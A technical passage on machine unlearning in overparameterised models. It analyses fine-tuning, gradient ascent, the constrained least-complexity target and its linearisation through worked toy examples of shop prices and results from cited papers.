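Fine-tuning, or continuing to train on the retained set, fails to unlearn even with unlimited steps. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) models fine-tuning in overparameterised linear regression as finding the fit to the retained data that is nearest to the trained model, and retraining as finding the fit with the smallest norm. The paper proves that the fine-tuned model still has zero loss on the forget set, whether or not the retained and deleted records share features, while the retrained model generally does not.

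Small training errors barely change this result. If the shop had stopped training at $(1.01, 1.99, 0)$, fine-tuning on the apple receipt would bring the apple price to 1 and leave the pear price at 1.99, because every gradient is a multiple of $(1,0,0)$. Ding and colleagues also deleted a whole class of images from CIFAR-10, and fine-tuning got 8.36 on a forgetting score where retraining got 100.

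Gradient ascent on the forget set moves the model in a direction that depends on the leftover error. At $(1, 1.99, 0)$, the prediction for the deleted basket is one cent too low. With a step size of 0.1, each ascent step multiplies that error by 1.4. After 20 steps the error is about 8.37 euros, and the prices are roughly $(-3.18, -2.19, 0)$. The apple price is now wrong as well as the pear price, because the deleted basket contained both. If the pear price had started at 2.01, both prices would have risen instead. The retrained model's prediction for that basket is 2 euros too low. The run that starts at 1.99 passes this error between its fifteenth and sixteenth steps, while the run that starts at 2.01 never reaches it.

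In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) analyse this kind of growth for methods that combine descent on the retained set with ascent on the forget set. They assume, as Theorem 2.1 does, that every record's gradient is zero at the trained minimum, but they start unlearning a small random distance from it. The gradient there is roughly the curvature multiplied by the displacement, so each step multiplies the displacement by a random matrix.

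Chang and Khanna prove that there is a threshold above which the displacement grows without limit, and a similar one below which it can shrink to zero. The thresholds depend on the step size, the batch size and "coherence", a measure of how closely the steep directions of different records line up. When the steep directions of the retained and deleted records line up, descent and ascent largely cancel, and the model stays near its old minimum.

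Chang and Khanna trained an image network on CIFAR-10 to 100% training accuracy and chose a tenth of the training data to forget. The average forget loss was 0.0016 at the start, 0.0024 after 50 steps, 0.07 after 200 and 2.5 after 450. With noisier images, which the network had to memorise more, the loss reached 5.6 after 450 steps. So a loss-gradient method can move away from an almost perfect fit if it runs for long enough. Chang and Khanna count this as successful unlearning, but they recorded only the forget loss, which isn't enough to show that, since the shop's prices of $(-3.18,-2.19,0)$ have also moved away from the original fit.

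The order of training also affects the result. Suppose the shop trains on one receipt until it fits, and then on the other. If the apple receipt comes first, the prices go to $(1,0,0)$ and then $(2,1,0)$. In the opposite order, they go to $(1.5,1.5,0)$ and then $(1,1.5,0)$. Gradient ascent on the apple-and-pear receipt leaves the first model unchanged, because that model fits the receipt exactly, but it moves the second model steadily further from fitting it.

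In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study overparameterised linear regression trained in two stages. They prove that two models trained on the same data in opposite orders move apart exponentially fast under the same gradient ascent, so after enough steps at most one of them can be close to a given retrained model. They also found that training order affects unlearning in language models. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the targeted responses by 7.9 if the model had learned them in the first of four training stages, but by only 0.18 if in the last.

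### Two cases where loss gradients still work

Theorem 2.1 does not apply to a model trained with a penalty on large parameters, because such a model does not fit its data exactly. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) proves that, for linear regression with this penalty, the trained model has zero error on the forget set only if the retrained model does too. The forget gradient is therefore not zero if there is anything to unlearn. This is why the Newton step (the influence step, with the same penalty kept in both problems) can reach the retrained model exactly, as it does in the method of Sekhari and colleagues.

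The shop can check this by minimising the sum of squared errors plus 0.1 times the squared norm. With both receipts, the best prices are about $(1.07, 1.76, 0)$, and the prediction for the deleted basket is about 0.176 euros too low. The retained receipt contains no pears, so the only curvature in the pear direction comes from the penalty. The step therefore divides the error by 0.1 and subtracts the result, 1.76, from the pear price, which leaves zero. It ends at $(0.91, 0, 0)$, the same prices as retraining with the penalty.

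With this penalty, the retained-fit error on the apple is 9 cents. A smaller penalty reduces that error, but with a penalty of 0.001, the error on the deleted basket is only about 0.2 cents, and the step has to multiply it by 1,000, along with any imprecision left over from training. With no penalty, the step becomes zero divided by zero.

The theorem also needs a loss with a lowest point. The logistic loss, which is common for classifiers, has none because it keeps falling as a correct prediction becomes more confident. Its gradients shrink during training but never reach zero. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves that one ascent step of the right size can still achieve unlearning with this loss, for linear classifiers and for small networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero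 otherwise.

Training with this loss brings the parameters close to a weighted sum with one term for each record. In a linear classifier, each term is a multiple of that record's input. The gradient of the deleted record's loss is parallel to that record's term, so a step of the right length subtracts the term and leaves the others unchanged.

The proof requires nearly orthogonal inputs, and the shop's receipts are not nearly orthogonal. The trained prices are $2\,(1,1,0) - (1,0,0)$. Subtracting the deleted receipt's term leaves $(-1,0,0)$, so the retained apple gets a price of minus 1 euro. Melamed and colleagues also varied the step size in a network trained on ten points, and values far from the theoretical one gave a worse result.

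### The constrained problem

The constrained target is the simplest model that fits the retained data. Block and colleagues write simplicity as a complexity measure $R$, such as the norm, and define the target as

$$\theta_r^* \in \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; R(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta \in \underset{\theta'}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; J(\theta'; D_r).$$

The notation "argmin" means the set of parameters at which a function is lowest. The problem has two levels. The inner level, on the right, gives every parameter setting with the lowest possible retained loss, and the outer level selects the one with the smallest $R$. If the model is too small to fit its data and has a single best setting, the inner level contains only that setting, so $R$ has no effect and the definition agrees with the usual one for underparameterised models.

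When the model can fit the retained data exactly, the inner level is just a list of equations, one for each retained record:

$$\min_\theta\; R(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\theta, x_i) = y_i \;\text{ for every } (x_i,y_i) \in D_r.$$

The shop example has only one equation, $\theta_1 = 1$, so the squared norm is $1 + \theta_2^2 + \theta_3^2$, which is lowest when the other two prices are zero. In a neural network the equations are nonlinear, and solving them from scratch amounts to retraining, so Block and colleagues replace each equation with a linear approximation around the trained model.

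Neither problem uses the forget set. If the deleted receipt had shown 300 euros, the trained prices would have been $(1,299,0)$, but the constrained target would still be $(1,0,0)$. When the problem has a single solution, that solution depends only on the retained data, the form of the model and $R$, so it cannot reveal more about a deleted record than those already do. This is true even if $R$ has little to do with how the developer trains models, so the definition is useful even where it does not match retraining.

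However, the choice of $R$ can undo this. Fine-tuning, as Ding and colleagues model it, solves the same constrained problem with $R(\theta) = \|\theta - \theta^*\|_2$, the distance from the trained model. The constraints leave out the forget set, but the solution is $\theta^*$ itself, which was trained on it. A developer must therefore choose $R$ without using the trained parameters or the deleted records.

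### What each complexity measure selects

In a linear model, minimizing the parameter norm $\|\theta\|_2$ gives the one fit that has no component orthogonal to the retained inputs. Block and colleagues also cite results linking the simplest interpolating model to good predictions on new data, but this tendency does not hold for every dataset. In the shop example, the target model sets the prices of pears and mangoes to zero because there is no evidence about them, not because zero is a plausible price.

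A different norm can select different parameters. If $R$ is the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, the target for the three-price shop is still $(1,0,0)$. But for the earlier shop with two prices and the constraint $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 4$, every point on the segment from $(4,0)$ to $(0,4)$ is a solution, because the absolute values always add up to 4 there. The trained prices of $(3,1)$ lie on that segment, so the shop could return them unchanged and still meet the definition.

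Block and colleagues study two other measures. One is for linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices. Such a network makes the same predictions as a single linear model, called the effective predictor. If $R$ is the norm of the effective predictor, minimizing it determines the network's predictions but not its individual layers. In the smallest case, $f(x) = c\,a\,x$, a retained record with input 1 and label 4 requires only that $ca = 4$. The parameters could be $c = 2$ and $a = 2$, or $c = 3$ and $a = 4/3$. If 3 were the label of a deleted record, the second setting would still contain it, although both networks make identical predictions. This $R$ is therefore suitable for a developer who releases only predictions, but one who releases the parameters needs a stricter measure.

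The other measure is the number of active neurons in a network with one hidden layer. Minimizing it gives the narrowest network that fits the retained data. Nobody has a general formula for that width. According to earlier work that Block and colleagues cite, $n_r + 1$ neurons are always enough for $n_r$ retained records, and with ReLU units some datasets need at least $n_r - 2$.

Minimizing the number of neurons limits how much a network can store, but the remaining neurons can still store deleted data. Suppose the shop's model is a single ReLU neuron with input weights $(1,2,0)$ and output weight 1. It predicts 1 for the apple and 3 for the apple and pear, so it fits both receipts. A network with no neurons always predicts zero, so fitting the retained receipt takes at least one. The trained network is therefore already a solution to the constrained problem, and it still predicts the deleted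 total.

Block and colleagues say in their conference slides that the target reflects only the retained data "for suitable R". For a developer who releases the parameters, "suitable" should mean that $R$ has a single minimiser among the models that fit the retained data, or at least that the choice among several minimisers does not depend on the trained model.

### When the target equals the retraining reference

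For linear regression with squared loss and more parameters than records, retraining by gradient descent from zero gives exactly the least-norm target. This holds when the retained records do not contradict one another and the steps are small enough for training to converge.

1. Gradient descent from zero stays in the span of the retained inputs, so when it converges, it ends at a fit, $\hat\theta$, that lies in the span.
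2. There is only one such fit. The difference between two fits gives a prediction of zero on every retained input, so it is orthogonal to the span. If both fits are in the span, their difference is in the span too, and the only vector that is both in the span and orthogonal to it is zero.
3. Any other fit has the form $\hat\theta + z$, with $z$ orthogonal to the span. By Pythagoras, its squared norm is $\|\hat\theta\|_2^2 + \|z\|_2^2$, which is larger than that of $\hat\theta$.

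The order of the records doesn't affect the final model as long as training continues until the model fits all of them, because the gradient of every batch is also in the span. Retraining then produces a single reference model rather than a distribution of models, so a method that computes the constrained target is exact in the distributional sense.

This equality no longer holds when the starting values are random. If the shop draws each starting price at random, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 cents, retraining on the apple receipt brings the apple price to 1 and leaves the other two at their starting values. The reference is then a distribution of models centred on $(1,0,0)$, which a method that always returns $(1,0,0)$ does not match. The shop can restore exactness by drawing new random values for the pear and mango prices.

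If the starting point $\theta_0$ is known, the right measure is $R(\theta) = \|\theta - \theta_0\|_2$. Gradient descent ends at the fit nearest to its starting point, which is why it went from $(1,0)$ to $(2.5,1.5)$ in the two-price shop example. So even in linear regression, the developer has to derive $R$ from the training procedure for the target to match retraining.

### Neural networks

For some neural networks, the norm is approximately the right measure. Melamed and colleagues build on earlier proofs about homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the parameters by a factor scales the output by a fixed power of it. When training such a network on a two-class problem with the logistic loss in very small steps, once the loss is low enough, its parameters approach the direction of a solution to

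$$\min_\theta\; \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(\theta,x_i) \ge 1 \;\text{ for every record},$$

where the labels $y_i$ are 1 or $-1$. This closely resembles the constrained problem, with inequalities in place of equations. But "solution" here means a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. In a linear classifier such a point is always the true minimum. In a nonlinear network it might not be, so retraining can settle at a model with a larger norm than the constrained target.

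*Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) proves that, with squared loss, no explicit function of the parameters exactly describes which of the fitting models gradient descent selects. This holds even for a single ReLU neuron, although an approximate description is possible in that case. In this setting, a developer therefore cannot make the constrained target match retraining exactly by searching for a better $R$.

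Training can also move away from the solution with the smallest norm. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, studied matrix factorisation, in which a linear network learns to fill in the missing entries of a table of numbers. In a two-by-two table, suppose the top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, the bottom-right is 0, and the top-left is missing. The completion with the smallest norm sets the missing entry to 0.

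Training can instead send the missing entry towards infinity. Every exact completion has a determinant of $-1$, but gradient descent in very small steps never changes the determinant's sign. A network that starts with a positive determinant can therefore approach the known entries but never match them exactly. As the bottom-right entry shrinks towards zero, the missing top-left entry must grow larger and larger to keep the determinant positive. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) puts the probability of this divergence at one half or more over random starting values. As the missing entry grows, the table approaches rank one, where each row is a multiple of the other. Razin and Cohen suggest that rank predicts what training selects here better than any norm does.

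A developer may also train a large network in stages. The retrained reference model then depends on the order of the stages, as in the experiments of Yu and colleagues. The constrained target is the same for every order, so it can match at most one of several different retrained models.

In their experiments on image networks, Zhao and colleagues instead define the reference as the model reached by retraining from the trained parameters. This is workable because their penalty on large parameters keeps shrinking them along directions that the retained data do not constrain.

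A developer using the constrained target for a neural network can therefore defend one of two claims. The weaker claim is that the target contains nothing from the forget set beyond what is in the retained data, which requires only a suitable $R$. The stronger claim is that the target is the model retraining would have produced. Theory supports the stronger claim for linear regression but not for deep networks in general, so the developer would have to test it by retraining.

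Even the weaker claim needs care, because the parameter norm can have several minimisers. In the network $f(x) = c\,a\,x$ with $ca = 4$, the squared norm $c^2 + a^2$ is lowest at both $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$. Block and colleagues show that wider linear networks have infinitely many minimisers, all with the same predictions. Their construction gives every layer the same norm and links neighbouring layers through a unit vector that can point in any direction. A method that starts from the trained model may well end at the nearest minimiser, and those directions could then retain information about the deleted records. A developer who plans to release the parameters can prevent this by drawing the directions at random after the deletion.

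## Linearising the constraint and measuring the loss of fit

Suppose the shop uses the smallest two-layer linear network, in which the price of an apple is the product of two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The predicted total for $x$ apples is $f(\theta,x) = abx$. The retained receipt is for one apple at 1 euro, and training ended at $(a,b) = (2, 0.5)$, which fits it. The settings that fit the receipt form the curve $ab = 1$. The points on this curve with the smallest norm are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, which make the same predictions.

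In a large network, searching the curved surface of models that fit the retained data would amount to retraining, so Block and colleagues search the flat surface tangent to it at the trained model.

### Deriving the constraint

Write the unlearned parameters as $\theta^* + \Delta$, where $\theta^*$ is the trained model and $\Delta$ is the drift. A first-order Taylor expansion treats each prediction as if it changed at a constant rate:

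$$f(\theta^*+\Delta, x_i) \approx f(\theta^*, x_i) + \nabla f(\theta^*, x_i)^\top \Delta.$$

The trained model interpolates, so $f(\theta^*, x_i)$ already equals the label $y_i$. To first order, the new model still predicts $y_i$ if the last term is zero. The linearised problem is therefore

$$\min_\Delta\; R(\theta^*+\Delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla f(\theta^*, x_i)^\top \Delta = 0 \;\text{ for every } (x_i,y_i)\in D_r.$$

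The drift must be orthogonal to the prediction gradient of every retained record. To set up this problem, the developer needs only those gradients, computed once at the trained parameters. The labels are not needed because the model already reproduces them. If there are $d$ parameters and $n_r$ retained records with linearly independent gradients, the allowed drifts form a subspace of dimension $d - n_r$, which is large when the model is heavily overparameterised.

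When $R$ is the squared norm, the solution is the projection of $\theta^*$ onto the span of the retained prediction gradients. In a linear model the prediction gradient is the input, so this is the same projection that took $(3,1)$ to $(2,2)$ in the two-price shop example. The Taylor expansion of a linear model is exact, so the linearised problem is the same as the original problem for any $R$.

The same constraint appeared earlier in work on teaching a network new tasks without damaging old ones. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) projects each update for a new task so that it is orthogonal to the prediction gradients of the old ones. It uses prediction gradients instead of loss gradients, which nearly vanish on well-fitted records. At an interpolating model the loss gradients are zero, so a constraint written with them would not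 rule out any drift.

In *Go Beyond Your Means*, Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025) show that the parameter settings that leave every retained loss unchanged form a smooth curved surface, and that the directions orthogonal to the retained loss gradients form its tangent space, the flat surface that touches it at one point. Their proof assumes that these gradients are linearly independent. This assumption fails at an interpolating model with squared loss, because the gradients are all zero, but the same argument works with predictions in place of losses.

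Shamsian and colleagues also say that staying on the curved surface would require projecting the parameters back onto it after each update, which they consider too much computation for a full retained set.

### The error that remains

Taylor's theorem also gives the size of what the approximation leaves out. If the prediction has continuous second derivatives, then for each retained record there is some point $\tilde\theta_i$ on the straight line from $\theta^*$ to $\theta^*+\Delta$ at which

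$$f(\theta^*+\Delta, x_i) - y_i = \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top\, \nabla^2 f(\tilde\theta_i, x_i)\,\Delta.$$

The matrix $\nabla^2 f$ holds the curvatures of the prediction, not of the loss. The retained-fit error is half the squared length of the drift times the curvature in the direction of the drift. If the curvature in any direction along that line is at most $K$ in absolute value, then

$$|f(\theta^*+\Delta, x_i) - y_i| \le \frac{K}{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2^2.$$

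If a developer can tolerate an error of $\tau$ on each record, any drift shorter than $\sqrt{2\tau/K}$ is safe. With $K=1$ and a tolerance of one cent, this limit is about 0.14.

For networks of ReLU units, the bound holds only for drifts that do not cross a kink, which is a point where a unit switches on or off. Suppose a network predicts the price of an apple as $\max(0,w_1)+\max(0,w_2)$ and training ended at $(1.5, 0.5)$, which predicts 2 euros. A drift of $(1,-1)$ satisfies the linearised constraint, and the curvature is zero wherever it is defined. But the new parameters, $(2.5,-0.5)$, predict 2.5 euros. The second unit switches off halfway along the drift, and after that nothing offsets the growth of the first.

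### A single step

In the model $f = abx$, the prediction gradient for one apple is $(b,a)$, or $(0.5, 2)$ at the trained parameters. The linearised constraint allows only points on the tangent line

$$0.5\,a + 2\,b = 2.$$

Projecting $(2, 0.5)$ onto the span of $(0.5, 2)$ gives the point on this line with the smallest norm:

$$\frac{2\cdot 0.5 + 0.5\cdot 2}{0.5^2+2^2}\,(0.5,\,2) \approx (0.235,\; 0.941).$$

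It predicts $0.235 \times 0.941 \approx 0.22$ euros for an apple that costs 1 euro. The drift is $\Delta \approx (-1.765, 0.441)$. Multiplying out the new prediction shows where the error comes from:

$$(a+\Delta_a)(b+\Delta_b) = ab + (b\,\Delta_a + a\,\Delta_b) + \Delta_a\Delta_b.$$

The first term is 1, the linearised constraint makes the bracket zero, and the last term is about $-0.7785$. The error formula gives exactly this last term, since the only nonzero second derivative of $ab$ is the mixed one, which equals 1.

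If the shop takes only a fraction $s$ of the step, both changes shrink by that fraction, so the prediction is $1 - 0.7785\,s^2$.

| Fraction $s$ | Parameters | Prediction | Size of error | Bound with $K=1$ | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.235, 0.941) | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1.65 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | (1.118, 0.721) | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | (1.824, 0.544) | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 1.90 |

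The bound is about twice the true error because the drift does not point in the direction of greatest curvature.

In the last row, a tenth of the step covers about a quarter of the difference between the trained model's norm (2.06) and the target's (1.41), and adds less than a cent of error. For short steps, the norm falls in proportion to $s$ while the error grows in proportion to $s^2$, which is why it helps to take many small steps and correct the fit between them.

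A drift penalty has the same effect. If the shop adds $\lambda\|\Delta\|_2^2$ to the squared norm it is minimising, the solution is the unpenalised step scaled by $s = 1/(1+\lambda)$. So $\lambda = 1$ gives half the step and $\lambda = 9$ gives a tenth.

### Why this is not a true relaxation

Block and colleagues call the linearised problem a relaxation, but it isn't one in the usual optimisation sense of an easier problem that allows at least everything the original allowed. It excludes the model the shop is looking for, $(1,1)$, because the left-hand side of the tangent-line equation is 2.5 there instead of 2. The tangent line meets the curve $ab=1$ only at the trained model, so any nonzero step along it loses some fit.

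The constrained target must fit the retained data, but a solution of the linearised problem can fit the data without being the target. If the linearised problem were a true relaxation, any solution that satisfied the original constraint would also solve the original problem, so a developer could confirm the target by checking the fit. For example, take the model $f(\theta,x) = (a+b^3)\,x$ with the same receipt, and suppose training ended at $(1,0)$. The tangent line is $a=1$, and its point of smallest norm is $(1,0)$ itself. The linearised problem therefore returns the trained model, which fits perfectly, although $(0.386, 0.85)$ also fits (to within rounding) and has a smaller norm, 0.93.

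In the $abx$ example, a developer can detect the loss of fit from the norm, without computing any predictions. Because $a^2+b^2 \ge 2ab$, every model with $ab=1$ has a norm of at least $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The full linearised step gives a norm of 0.97 and the half step gives 1.33, so neither model can fit the retained data. A developer who monitors only $R$ could mistake a low value for success.

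Nobody knows the smallest norm a deep network can have while still fitting the retained data, and a retrained model gives only an upper limit on it. A norm below the retrained model's is therefore a reason to check the predictions, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

### A network that ends up predicting zero

Block and colleagues show that the failure can be complete. Appendix C.4.1 of their paper describes a two-layer linear network whose linearised optimum predicts zero for every input. Readers can check each line of the argument using a network with six parameters.

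Let $f(\theta,x) = c^\top A x$, where $A$ is a two-by-two matrix and $c$ is a vector with two entries. The complexity measure $R$ is the norm of the effective predictor, $A^\top c$, which in this shop is the list of prices for apples and pears. Training on a receipt for an apple at 1 euro and one for a pear at 1 euro ended at

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad c = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

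The prices are $(1,1)$, which fit both receipts. A customer asks the shop to delete the pear receipt. The constrained target has prices of $(1,0)$, with $R = 1$.

The retained input is $x = (1,0)$. To first order, changing both layers changes its prediction by $\Delta_c^\top A x + c^\top \Delta_A x$, and the linearised constraint requires this sum to be zero. Now consider the drift

$$\Delta_c = -c,\qquad \Delta_A = A.$$

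1. The change to the output layer contributes $\Delta_c^\top A x = -c^\top A x = -1$.
2. The change to the first layer contributes $c^\top \Delta_A x = c^\top A x = 1$.
3. The two add up to zero, so the drift satisfies the linearised constraint exactly.
4. The new layers are $c + \Delta_c = 0$ and $A + \Delta_A = 2A$, so the new prices are $(0,0)$.
5. $R$ is now zero. No norm can be lower, so this drift is an optimum of the linearised problem.

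The apple now costs nothing, an error of $-1$. Expanding the new prediction in full gives

$$(c+\Delta_c)^\top(A+\Delta_A)\,x = \underbrace{c^\top A x}_{1} + \underbrace{\Delta_c^\top A x + c^\top \Delta_A x}_{0} + \underbrace{\Delta_c^\top \Delta_A x}_{-1} = 0.$$

The product of the two layers' changes accounts for the whole error, and the linearised constraint does not contain that product.

The same failure can occur in any two-layer linear network with any retained set. Setting $\Delta_c = -c$ and $\Delta_A = A$ satisfies every linearised constraint because the two first-order terms cancel for every input, so adding more retained records to the constraint would not prevent the failure. This drift is as long as the vector of trained parameters, far outside the region where a first-order expansion is reliable, and an $R$ that depends only on the predictor does not penalise the drift's length.

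Measuring the norm of all the parameters instead helps only partly. The linearised solution for the same network then has prices of about $(0.44, 0)$, so it correctly removes the pear price but also removes more than half of the apple price. A developer can avoid the product term by freezing all but one layer.

### How much curvature large networks have

Both examples involve tiny networks, and very wide ones can be much closer to linear. According to *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020), if the output layer is linear, the curvature of the prediction shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the width. Quadrupling the width of such a network therefore halves $K$ and the bound for a drift of the same length. The paper adds that some networks remain nonlinear even at infinite width.

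The result applies within a fixed distance of the starting parameters, and minimising the norm can take the model far beyond it. Suppose a network has a million parameters that were initialised randomly with magnitudes of about 1 and hardly changed during training. Their norm is about 1,000. The span of 10,000 retained gradients would contain roughly 1% of the squared norm, and the linearised solution removes the rest, so the drift is about 995. The curvature would have to be below about $2\times10^{-8}$ for the bound to guarantee an error below 0.01.

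Most of that drift comes from removing random starting values, which are unrelated to the deleted records. If $R$ is instead the distance from the starting parameters $\theta_0$, the linearised solution removes only the part of $\theta^*-\theta_0$ that is orthogonal to the retained gradients. The drift is then at most the distance the parameters moved in training.

In *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, Luong and Chen (2026) analyse language models in this way, taking the weights before fine-tuning as the starting point. They measure how well the linear approximation holds in a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the TOFU benchmark. They move the weights halfway back to their values before fine-tuning, train for 32 steps on the retained set, and double the resulting change in log-probabilities. This would give the retrained model's predictions if the model were linear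 and the training ran to convergence.

The drop specific to the forget set was 1.9 nats per token (log-probability in natural units), while the true gap to the retrained model was 2.45. The estimate therefore covered about four fifths of the gap. Some of the shortfall may come from stopping after 32 steps, so it can't all be attributed to curvature. Luong and Chen conclude that the approximation is accurate only locally and recompute it in every round, but they do not bound its error.

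Chang and Khanna defend linear approximations partly by citing experiments in which the loss near a well-trained minimum is close to quadratic. These experiments support the approximation for small drifts, but a developer can't tell from them whether a particular deletion needs only a small drift.

### Two other ways to lose fit

An unlearned model may fit the retained data badly because of curvature, or because the developer enforced the constraint on only some of the retained records. Storing one gradient for each of 50,000 records takes 200 gigabytes for a model with a million parameters, at four bytes per number. A classifier with ten classes has ten outputs, and so ten gradients, per record. *SketchOGD* (2023) calls this storage a major limitation of the method of Farajtabar and colleagues, and describes variants that keep only a random subset of the gradients or only their main directions.

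Predictions on a record outside the sample can change even to first order, because the drift need not be orthogonal to that record's gradient. In Luong and Chen's experiment, the correct tokens in unrelated text about fictional authors the model had never seen became about 2.6 times as probable, and training for longer on the retained set did not reduce the change.

Averaging the retained gradients saves memory, but an update orthogonal to the average can still change individual predictions. If the shop has retained receipts for an apple and for a pear, the average of their gradients is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Raising the apple price by a euro and lowering the pear price by a euro is orthogonal to that average, yet it makes both predictions wrong. Shamsian and colleagues compared the two approaches by making a small speech recogniser forget one speaker. When they restricted updates to small add-on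 modules and made each update orthogonal to the average retained gradient, the error rate on other speech was 41% and varied widely between speakers. The error rate was 16% when they used a separate constraint for each record in the batch.

The other possibility is that the trained model never fit the retained data exactly. The linearised constraint holds each prediction where it was, so a prediction that was 2 cents away from its label stays 2 cents away. Before any unlearning, the image classifiers that Shamsian and colleagues started from got 79% and 94% of their retained ImageNet photographs right, so a final accuracy of 79% for the weaker one would not be evidence of damage. To correct a starting error $e_i$ as well, the developer can require $\nabla f(\theta^*,x_i)^\top\Delta = -e_i$ instead of zero, which makes the constraint depend on the labels again.

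### Telling the causes apart

The three sources of error respond differently to the length of the step. For a fraction $s$ of the drift, the error on a retained record is approximately

$$f(\theta^*+s\Delta, x_i) - y_i \approx e_i + s\,\nabla f(\theta^*,x_i)^\top\Delta + \frac{s^2}{2}\,\Delta^\top\nabla^2 f(\theta^*,x_i)\,\Delta.$$

The starting error $e_i$ does not depend on $s$. The middle term is zero for every record in the constraint, so it can be nonzero only for records left out. The last term comes from curvature.

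Suppose the shop prices apples as $ab$, pears as $c$ and mangoes as $g$. The trained parameters are $(a,b,c,g) = (2, 0.5, 3, 4.98)$, and the retained receipts are for an apple at 1 euro, a pear at 3 euros and a mango at 5 euros. The shop enforces the constraint on the apple and the mango but leaves out the pear. Minimising the norm then gives these errors, in euros:

| Fraction $s$ | Apple (curvature) | Pear (left out) | Mango (poor initial fit) |
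|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.78 | −3.00 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | −0.0078 | −0.30 | −0.02 |
| 0.01 | −0.00008 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

Each time the step shrinks by a factor of 10, the apple error shrinks by a factor of 100, the pear error by a factor of 10, and the mango error stays the same.

In a real network one record can have all three errors at once. The developer can separate them by recording the predictions before unlearning, then again after a small step forwards along the drift and after an equal step backwards from the same starting point. Reversing the step flips the sign of the error from leaving a record out but not the sign of the curvature error. With $s = -0.1$, the pear is 30 cents too expensive instead of 30 cents too cheap, while the apple is still 0.78 cents too cheap. Half the difference between the forward and backward predictions therefore gives the error from leaving a record out,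 and their average minus the original prediction gives the curvature error.

This test should compare predictions rather than accuracy, since accuracy changes only when an error is large enough to alter the chosen class. It should cover retained records both inside and outside the constrained sample. If the model fits only the outside records worse, the obvious repair is a larger sample. If it also fits the inside records worse, and their errors shrink with the square of the step, adding records will not help, and the developer has to shorten the drift or restrict which parameters can move.

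Farajtabar and colleagues' results provide some of the same evidence, although they did not run this test. They trained a small network on five versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently, and stored only 200 gradients. Final accuracy on the first version was 79.5%, compared with 60.6% for ordinary sequential training and 93.2% for training on all the versions together. Storing more than 200 gradients brought diminishing returns, so leaving records out was probably not the main cause of the remaining loss. Larger learning rates made the results worse, as one would expect if curvature caused much of that loss.

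## Restricting the update so that the linearised answer is exact

In the model $f = abx$, the linearised step lost fit because $a$ and $b$ both changed and the constraint left out the product of their changes. If the shop freezes $a$ at 2, that product is zero. The prediction for one apple is then $2b$, which is linear in $b$, so the linearised constraint, $2\Delta_b = 0$, is exact.

The same holds for any model whose prediction is linear in the parameters the update may change. The linearisation error comes entirely from curvature, so if the curvature is zero in every permitted direction, the error is zero however far the parameters drift. The model then fits the retained records exactly as well as it did before.

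But with $a$ frozen, $b$ cannot move either, so the shop keeps $(2, 0.5)$ and never reaches the smaller $(1,1)$. Freezing parameters protects the fit but can make the constrained target unreachable. How much of it remains reachable depends on the model.

### Linear regression

In linear regression, the shop does not have to freeze anything, because solving the linearised problem with the norm as $R$ gives the constrained target (Block and colleagues, Theorem 4.1). It does so by the same projection that took $(3,1)$ to $(2,2)$. In the three-price shop, this projection takes $(1,2,0)$ to $(1,0,0)$.

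Any trained model that fits the retained receipts gives the same result. For example, if training had ended at $(1,2,7)$, the projection would still be $(1,0,0)$.

The theorem saves less work than one might expect. Let $X_r$ be the matrix whose rows are the retained inputs, and $y_r$ the list of their labels. If the rows are linearly independent, the projection is

$$X_r^\top (X_r X_r^\top)^{-1} X_r\,\theta^* = X_r^\top (X_r X_r^\top)^{-1} y_r,$$

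because the trained model fits, so $X_r\theta^* = y_r$. The right-hand side is the standard formula for the least-norm fit. A shop that computes the projection this way has retrained. It can save time if it kept the inverse from the original training, which it can update cheaply when only a few records leave. Otherwise, the theorem is mainly useful as a check that the linearised problem gives the right answer where the answer is already known.

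### Linear networks: moving only the first layer

A linear network with $L$ layers predicts $f(\theta,x) = c^\top A_{L-1}\cdots A_1 x$. The weights above the first layer multiply into one vector, $q = A_2^\top\cdots A_{L-1}^\top c$, so the prediction is $q^\top A_1 x$. The effective predictor (the list of prices in the shop example) is $w = A_1^\top q$. With $q$ frozen, the prediction is linear in $A_1$.

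Lemma 1 gives the update explicitly. Split the trained predictor into a piece in the span of the retained inputs and a piece orthogonal to it, $w^* = w_\parallel + w_\perp$. Then change only the first layer, by

$$\Delta_{A_1} = -\frac{q\,w_\perp^\top}{\|q\|_2^2}.$$

The new predictor is

$$(A_1+\Delta_{A_1})^\top q = w^* - w_\perp\frac{q^\top q}{\|q\|_2^2} = w_\parallel,$$

which is the least-norm predictor that fits the retained data. The formula fails only if $q$ is zero, and such a network already predicts zero for everything.

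Theorem 4.2 shows that if $R$ is the norm of the predictor and only the first layer $A_1$ may change, the solution to the linearised problem has the same predictor as the constrained target. The linearised constraint is exact in this case, and changing $A_1$ alone can produce any predictor, so the restriction rules none out.

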